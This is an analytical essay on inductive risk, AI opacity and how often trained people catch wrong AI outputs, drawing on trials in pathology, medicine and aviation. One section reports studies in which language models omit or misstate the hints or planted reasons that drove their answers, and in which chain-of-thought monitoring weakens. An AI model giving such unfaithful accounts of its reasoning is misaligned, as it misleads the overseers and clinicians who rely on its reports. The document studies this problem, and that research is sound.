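Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make a value judgement when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Wavell, writing on the place of values in science, quotes Rudner's two examples. We should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

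One objection is that scientists don't have to accept anything, because they could report that a hypothesis is 95% likely and leave others to decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports 95% has already accepted a claim about the probability. Even if the objection holds for scientists, it doesn't apply to the pharmacist, who has to give the higher dose of vancomycin or withhold it.

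Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that the consequences of error also matter at earlier stages of research, such as choosing methods and interpreting data. Her examples come from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. For example, a pathologist examining rat liver slides must decide whether doubtful growths count as tumours. Counting them makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose the public to harm.

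Developers of dosing software make similar choices. They might train a model to treat an overdose as twice as bad as an underdose, or as equally bad, and a pharmacist who sees only "1,500 mg" can't tell which. But the hospital could learn a lot about that choice without seeing inside the software, by counting how often its doses turn out too high and how often too low.

### Does knowledge depend on what is at stake?

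Some philosophers go further and claim that whether a person knows something depends on the stakes. Jason Stanley defends this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), using an example adapted from Keith DeRose. Hannah and Sarah drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to pay in their wages and see a long queue. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago and suggests coming back tomorrow. If they have no urgent bills, it seems natural to say that Hannah knows the bank will be open. Now suppose they will miss an important payment unless the money is in the account by Saturday, and Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours. Hannah's memory is as good as before, but it no longer seems right to say that she knows.

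Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support the same conclusion with a principle about action. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open tomorrow, she can rely on that fact in deciding what to do, so she can go home. But she clearly shouldn't go home with the payment at risk, so she doesn't know that the bank will be open.

Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect what Hannah should do but not what she knows. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who saw a patient in the morning and decided to remove the left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, the surgeon stops to read the notes. A student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. If the nurse is right, a person can know something and still be obliged to verify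 it. The reply also avoids an odd consequence of the stakes-sensitive view, that Hannah could stop knowing the bank's hours just by opening a bill.

Which side is right matters little for verification. Both agree that Hannah should join the queue and that the surgeon should read the notes. Both also treat the harm from a mistake as a direct reason for caution. Opacity can't be a direct reason in the same way, because hiding the software's formula doesn't make a wrong dose more harmful to the patient. If opacity calls for more checking, it must affect how likely the dose is to be wrong, how likely the pharmacist is to notice an error, or what the hospital owes the patient.

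### Why people want reasons

A pharmacist who can't see the weight and kidney result behind a recommended dose is less likely to catch an error in it by reading it. Opacity can also hide that a system is right for a bad reason. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes a model that was supposed to interpret X-rays but relied on writing that showed what type of equipment took them. A model like this can score well because hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its accuracy could fall sharply in a hospital that used the same machine for everyone.

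Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start. Rudin objects to the common practice of adding a separate explanation to a black box. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user won't know which.

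An understandable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) otherwise argues against making explanation a condition of use, but it cites a study of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS's formula is secret, yet the score did no better than a simple model with two inputs. That is a good reason for a court not to buy COMPAS, but it doesn't show how thoroughly to check the output of a black box that has no good substitute.

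Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people affected by a decision have a right to an explanation, based on their interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. If a lender refuses a loan because of an AI system's score, for example, an applicant who doesn't know the reasons can't correct a mistake in the file, challenge an unfair rule or work out what to change before applying again. Unlike the argument about hidden errors, this one applies even when the lender's decision is correct.

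### Why good results may be enough

Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine has long managed without the kind of explanation that critics demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain how lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that these drugs helped patients. London also warns that a convincing theory can distract people from checking whether a treatment works.

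Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such beats can lead to sudden death. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Any of the doctors could have explained the prescription clearly, but only comparing patients' outcomes revealed the harm.

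Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue more generally that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if no one can follow its workings. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that small changes in the input don't cause erratic results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. But they add that a justified belief isn't enough to justify acting, because the doctor still has to decide what is desirable for the patient. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in an AI system, while experience of interacting with it as a black box is both.

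These arguments work only if someone has measured the system's reliability and keeps measuring it. Aspirin's chemistry stays the same from year to year, but a vendor may update its software, and a hospital's patients may change. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study of performance after release. For the other devices, a hospital's evidence of reliability may be out of date.

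### Surgeons are black boxes too

Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside an AI system can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. But they reject the claim that this kind of understanding should decide whether anyone may use the system, which they call the open-box fallacy. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar conditions for each use of an AI system, and they propose a measure called Verification Coverage to report which ones are in place.

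They also argue that seeing inside a system doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it. In one clinical study they cite, researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers.

A hospital can question a surgeon, but people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the pair's quality, and none mentioned its position. Questioning a surgeon is still useful, because a good answer refers to things other people can examine. If the surgeon says a scan shows a growth on the left kidney, a colleague can look at the scan.

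Another reply is that a surgeon's record is a better guide to the next operation than an AI system's record is to the next task. Konrad and colleagues provide evidence for this themselves. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management task, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those working without it. A strong record on one task may therefore be weak evidence of how a system will perform on another that looks similar. Konrad and colleagues conclude that institutions should authorise AI systems separately for each use, so that the record comes from the task in question.

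This answers the objection about records, but authorising a system doesn't settle whether to check its outputs. A hospital may be right to license the dosing software for intensive care, as it was right to employ Brown's surgeon, and still require someone to check before each irreversible step.

### A proof that its believers need not understand

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether opacity itself matters, because its results can be checked almost perfectly. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more reads of the data than a quantum computer.

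PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with a dial that reads between 0 and 1 and is wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own positive or negative amount to the reading when all its switches are on. If v is the variance of the reading across all the settings, the conjecture is that there is at least one switch that, when flipped, changes the reading on average by at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are.

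PSI's system found a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes every step of a proof in a formal language. A component called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof of the conjecture he posed with Andris Ambainis. He believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. In 2019, the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had announced a 19-page proof that turned out to be wrong. Before studying it carefully, Aaronson had written in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked very approachable and clear. In this case, being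 able to read a proof easily or question the people who wrote it was a poor guide to whether it was correct.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement and its definitions to check that they express what mathematicians meant. For example, a careless translation of the conjecture might allow the effect of the most influential switch to shrink as the number of switches grows. That version is easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would be useless for the question about quantum computers. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

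Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that PSI put both its theorem and the original conjecture into formal language. The physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Once people have confirmed that the statement is the right one, a reader who can't follow the proof has no reason to demand another check merely because an AI system found it.

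Few decisions outside mathematics have a check this strong. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, such as Lean's, from empirical checks, such as clinical trials, and institutional checks, such as appeals against a refused loan. Formal checks are decisive only within the system people have specified, and empirical checks give only probabilities. No program can certify that 1,500 mg is the right dose for a particular patient. The pharmacist has to rely on checks that miss some errors, so reasons could still be useful if they helped find those errors.

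### Can a model's stated reasons be trusted?

As in the triangle example, a language model's written reasons may omit what drove its answer. Researchers often test for this by giving a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In tests that Yanda Chen and colleagues ran in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

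Young (2026) reports those figures in *Lie to Me* and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using a keyword search, Young also found that models mentioned the hints about 87.5% of the time in their preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

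Asking a model to explain its output doesn't reliably reveal the reason for it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century and inserted a reason to leave out Einstein. Across 50 such requests, the models normally included the expected item more than 99% of the time, but only 7% to 44% of the time after the insertion. When asked why the item was missing, the models disclosed the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible, depending on the model, and in 1% to 18% if it was an outburst of hatred for humans. They usually gave an unrelated reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Because the researchers planted the reasons, the experiment doesn't show how often explanations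 are false in ordinary use.

Evidence also suggests that explanations carry real information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other AI models then predicted its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the explanation. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 30% of the errors.

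But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model making predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This evidence may already make the newest systems look better than they are. Davies and Bearman report that leading developers have found the written reasoning of some recent models harder to monitor (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Wang, Low and colleagues expect this to continue as models become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

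A better view of a model's internal workings wouldn't necessarily make its outputs easier to check. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found cases of each without the other. In a study of security vulnerabilities, they found evidence of relevant information inside the models, but a monitor that had the reference answer still did no better than always guessing the most common result. In a study of factual questions, a monitor correctly identified which answers a misleading hint had changed, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes.

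A stated reason is therefore most useful as a suggestion about what to check. If the dosing software reports that the last blood level was below target, the pharmacist can look it up and may find a mistake. But confirming that the level was below target wouldn't show that 1,500 mg is the right dose.

### Two programs with the same record

The two dosing programs have the same record of errors, but only the first shows its formula. If conditions stay as they were when the hospital compiled the record, the hidden formula is no reason to check the second program's doses more thoroughly, because both programs are equally likely to be wrong and a recalculation is equally likely to catch an error in either.

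Conditions may change, however. Suppose both programs learned to recommend lower doses on one ward because most patients with kidney disease were there, and the hospital then moves those patients elsewhere. A pharmacist who could see the ward number in the first program's formula might predict that its doses would be wrong after the move. With the second program, nobody would have any warning until wrong doses began to appear.

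This matters less when the check is more thorough. In the earlier example, with a loss of 10,000 from a wrong dose, suppose the move raises the error rate from 5% to 20%. The value of using the software's doses unchecked falls from −25 to −1,600. With the quick read, it falls from 125 to −700. With the recalculation, it falls only from 70 to −20, but it is now negative, so the hospital should stop using the software. Opacity is therefore a good reason to retest a system whenever the patients, the equipment or the software changes, and to avoid relying on its past record alone, but it isn't a reason to add a second recalculation to every dose.

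The duty to give reasons is different, because no amount of checking can satisfy it. Suppose a benefits office stops a family's payments on the recommendation of an AI system, and three officials independently confirm the result. The family still can't tell whether the office used the wrong income or applied a rule it shouldn't have. As Konrad and colleagues point out, an organisation can sometimes help people contest a decision without explaining how the system works internally. The office could run the system again with different figures and tell the family that their payments would have continued if their recorded income had been €200 a month lower. If the recorded income is wrong, the family can then contest the decision. But this doesn't show that the rule is lawful or fair. To show that, an official has to justify the decision from the law and the facts of the case, without relying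 on the system's recommendation. If no official can do so, the office still owes the family an explanation, however accurate the system is.

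## How often do trained people accept wrong AI outputs?

In the earlier example, the pharmacist's quick read of a vancomycin dose is a better choice than recalculation only if it catches at least 39% of the errors. In two recent studies, pathologists caught 22% of wrong AI outputs and junior clinicians caught 16%. Most other studies report the share of all decisions that AI made worse, which is usually much smaller but is a poor measure of how well people checked.

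### From cockpits to clinics

Psychologists first measured automation bias in flight simulators. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulated trip during which a false message reported an engine fire, while the other engine instruments looked normal. The pilots shut down the engine, and many remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator never displayed. In a related experiment, students who monitored a simulated flight without a computerised aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to, while students with an aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce. A later study by the same group found that crews of two did no better than individuals. It also found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to act on wrong automated advice, but no less likely to miss events that the automation failed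 to announce.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) attributed these results to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks looks most often where trouble seems likely, so once an automated system has worked well for a while, its user checks the underlying information less often, or looks at it without taking it in. On this account, the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and instructions to be careful won't remove it, because dividing limited attention this way usually works.

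Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence from medicine and recommended counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician's answer is right at first and wrong after computer advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that the studies in this review found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

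A rate of negative consultations is hard to interpret when it is calculated over every decision in the study, because many of those decisions came after correct advice, which couldn't have misled anyone. The rate depends both on how often the computer was wrong and on how often clinicians followed its wrong advice.

### Why the harm can look small

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar rate. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a figure that laboratories use to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right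 the first time switched to the wrong side of 25%, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29 others, the AI's estimate led a participant to correct a wrong answer.

The participants gave up a right answer in 7% of the 560 estimates, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 560 came with a prediction on the wrong side of 25%. If 80 did, the participants gave up a right answer in almost half of the cases where the AI could have misled them. If 300 did, the share was about one in eight.

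In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system for reading lung tissue slides. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI's prediction, with four weeks between the two rounds, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The pathologists were right without the AI and wrong with it in only 32 pairs (0.6%). They had adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of those (0.2% of all pairs).

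The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, or 2.3% of the total. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of these (21.7%) and the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 (77.5%). The harm looks small partly because the AI was rarely wrong, so the pathologists accepted only about 18 wrong predictions per 1,000 readings. If the AI had been wrong in 20% of readings and the pathologists had accepted the same share of its errors, they would have accepted 155 per 1,000.

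An error rate can rise that much when a system is used on new patients. In a separate part of the study, the researchers tested PulmoFoundation on consecutive patients at one hospital. One task was to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, which the system had done very well in earlier tests. Among 300 patients whose nodes were clear, it wrongly predicted spread in 95. If doctors had accepted those predictions as readily as the pathologists accepted wrong diagnoses, they would have been misled about 74 of the 300.

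The harm figure is also low because in 81 of the 93 matching cases, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI too, so those errors don't count as harm from adopting its advice. But the patient still gets a wrong diagnosis, supported by both a pathologist and an AI system. Relative self-reliance (RSR) also leaves out these errors. It is at most 68% (26 out of 38), which it would reach if all 26 right diagnoses came from pathologists who had also been right alone. The same readings can therefore give a detection rate of 22%, an RSR of up to 68% and a harm rate of 0.2%. An organisation that wants to know whether its review step catches errors needs the detection rate.

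The 22% is a rough estimate. Every pathologist read every case, so the 120 readings come from only 15 cases that the AI got wrong, and the errors in a different 15 might have been much easier or harder to catch.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered recommendations. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of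 cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the physicians' top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Physicians who read the wrong advice probably caught it less often than that, because the 62% also includes physicians who never consulted the AI. Consulting it was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did.

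The trial also doesn't establish that wrong advice was worse than no advice, since both groups had access to the AI. Some of the gap may come from help that the second group didn't get. An earlier randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include cases without AI, and it showed that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be on their own. They diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI, but only about 62% when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, note that visual explanations of the predictions did not eliminate this effect.

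In the study with the lowest detection rate, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in September 2026, and these figures come from *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a newsletter article for doctors (Ashoo, 2026). The 15.8% isn't directly comparable with the pathologists' 22%, because finding a false sentence in a long text is a different task from choosing a diagnosis. More experienced doctors might have detected more.

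There is no comparable figure for most AI errors in everyday consultations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists, then had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six of the cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with access to AI scored higher, but the study doesn't report how often physicians caught bad advice. Some AI systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in as many as 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors a physician would have had to catch were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test.

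### Why people miss the errors

Omissions are hard to catch because a plan with a missing test looks complete. A physician who checks every line against the guidelines will find them all correct. To notice the gap, the physician has to work out independently what the plan should contain, which takes about as much effort as writing it. The students with the silent flight aid had the same difficulty.

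People miss more errors when they have other tasks to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

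Time pressure has a less certain effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants abandoned a right answer because of wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown, and in the same number without it. But the resulting wrong answers missed the true percentage by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to establish the size of the effect, and a countdown on each image is unlike the pressure on a real pathologist, which comes from the backlog of specimens.

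Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the lung trial, a pathologist met a wrong prediction in about one case in 44. If the same effect applies to people who check AI outputs, they will miss a larger share of a more accurate system's errors. Total harm may still fall because there are fewer errors, but by less than the error rate does.

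Language models add the problem that wrong answers read as well as right ones. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). The students were beginners and had little knowledge to help them resist a plausible explanation. Experts can be misled in another way. Ashoo points out that an AI system can summarise each of several studies accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them together, so a doctor who checks every citation finds no errors.

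Trained people discount bad advice to some extent, but it can still influence their answers. Rosbach and colleagues calculated that a 10-point difference in the AI's estimate moved the participant's final answer by about 7 points when the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's own, and by 3 points when it was further from the truth.

### Does long use of AI erode the skill to check it?

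More experienced participants in that experiment relied on the AI less, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates probably did too. If doctors become worse at a task because an AI system usually does it for them, they may also lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system and then used it for some examinations but not others. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4%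 of patients before and 22.4% after.

A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't prove that AI caused it. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have kept their skill but been busier, or searched less thoroughly because they no longer had the AI's markings. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work for months with or without AI, then test both groups unaided on the same recordings.

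The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas, not whether they catch an AI system's mistakes. The two skills overlap most when the system fails to mark an adenoma, because only a doctor who would have found it unaided will catch the error. If the system instead marks a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor only has to judge that one spot. Skill loss would therefore do the most harm when the system misses an adenoma.

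### When human corrections make things worse

Several trials suggest that people should challenge AI less, contrary to the evidence so far. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a later trial of 92 physicians, covered decisions about treatment and further tests. Bokov and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

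Inexperience with chatbots might explain the 2024 result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore customised GPT-4 to compare its analysis of a case with the clinician's and criticise both. Their trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this version with 70 clinicians on the cases from the 2024 trial. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either assisted group.

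Better design closed most of the gap, but adding a clinician still didn't improve on the AI. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Some interventions were clearly useful, as when one clinician noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the AI accepted the correction.

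The lung trial shows in more detail how human judgement can cancel out its own benefits. The published figures imply roughly this result for the AI-assisted readings:

| AI's prediction | Pathologist's final diagnosis right | Pathologist's final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (5,144 readings) | about 4,790 | about 350 |
| Wrong (120 readings) | 26 | 94 |

The pathologists corrected a wrong AI prediction 26 times and did not follow a correct one about 350 times. They scored 91.7%, but would have scored 97.7% by accepting every prediction. Although they accepted most of the AI's mistakes, most of their remaining errors came from relying on it too little.

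At the same detection rate, the pharmacist's quick read would catch 21.7% of wrong doses. With a loss of 10,000, it would be worth −16.5, only slightly better than no check at −25. If the pharmacist also rejected 7% of right doses, about the rate at which the pathologists went against right predictions, the value would fall to about −50. Skipping the quick read would then be better, and doing the recalculation, which is worth 70, would be better still.

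Counting errors equally may be unfair to the pathologists. Their 26 corrections would outweigh their 350 new mistakes if the average error they caught was more than about 13 times as harmful as the average one they introduced. That is possible if doctors are best at spotting disastrous advice, but the trial didn't measure this. The AI's high accuracy was also measured on only one set of cases. A hospital that accepted every prediction would benefit only while accuracy stayed high, and without independent checks it might not notice a decline.

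The scoring may also favour AI. In the NOHARM study, the automatic grader often treated an action as missing if the physician implied it but didn't write it down, which penalises people who write brief notes. The physicians still contributed useful recommendations that the AI left out, but they also discarded many of its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation they received from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they used it. This is a theoretical upper limit, since no physician worked that way, and in practice a longer list of tests and referrals has drawbacks that the score doesn't count.

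### What written cases leave out

In most of these trials, doctors read a written description of a patient and typed an answer. Everett and colleagues point out that such cases leave out core parts of diagnosis, such as questioning the patient, examining them and choosing tests. A language model may also have an advantage with tidy summaries like those in its training data. Its lead over doctors could shrink or disappear when the patient's story is confused and the crucial symptom isn't in the record.

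Being in a study could raise or lower detection rates. Participants know that researchers are watching, and Everett and colleagues reminded theirs that the AI could be wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in one group contained planted errors, far more than a doctor would normally expect from a hospital-approved system. All of this should make people more alert than they would be in ordinary work. But participants may also take less care because their mistakes hurt nobody, and a session of about an hour is too short to show how months of reliable advice affect attention.

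Written cases also prevent most kinds of verification. A participant can search the medical literature, but can't reweigh the patient, phone the laboratory or order a scan. Nor can a colleague or a later test result reveal the mistake before it does harm. The trials therefore mainly measure how well trained people judge an AI output by reading it and comparing it with what they already know. A ward that requires staff to recalculate from fresh measurements may catch many more errors than the 16% or 22% in these studies, provided they actually do so.

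## Do people check more carefully when more is at stake?

In most of the trials described so far, accepting a wrong AI output harmed nobody. Doctors and pharmacists might catch more errors when a real patient could suffer, and a rule requiring them to take more care with serious decisions is based on that assumption. In experiments, people with more to gain from being right often spend longer on a decision or consult the AI less, but they don't always catch more of its mistakes.

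### Why higher stakes should help

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's advice or work out an answer independently. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one incurs a penalty β, and working independently costs effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, a rational person accepts the advice whenever

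P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is how much accuracy the person will give up to avoid the effort. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny. The term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85% of the time on their own will accept advice that is right only 70% of the time. If the reward rises to 60 pence, the term shrinks to less than 2 points, and the same person should do the work.

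The formula also implies that when the stakes are very high, the effort term has almost no effect and the person follows whichever source seems more accurate. Someone who overestimates the AI's accuracy will therefore keep accepting its advice, however much is at stake.

The effect of an incentive also depends on what it rewards. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted photographs with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Two other groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus if they had worked out the right answer themselves. A bonus that was available only when the AI's confidence was low reduced overreliance and improved results. A smaller bonus on every photograph led participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

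### Holding people to account

Earlier researchers mostly studied accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify their performance to someone else. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students who had an automated aid and a set of gauges. They knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid sometimes made mistakes. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, the students followed 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students could have found every error by checking the gauges and map.

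Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making the airline pilots who faced the false engine-fire warning accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Telling employees they are responsible may not make them feel accountable.

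Later results are also mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision, which is probably the cheapest way for an organisation to raise the stakes, had no measurable effect on how thoroughly they checked the applicants' data. Telling them that the system could make errors increased some kinds of checking, but they didn't choose better applicants.

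### More time without better judgement

In Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2026), participants looked at "X-rays" of invented creatures built from eight blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease by looking for at least two symptoms from a list. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI system's recommendations. The AI was wrong about 12 of the 40.

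Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and offered them a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. Johnson told another 28 that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, showed them a warning on the screen, and offered them a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

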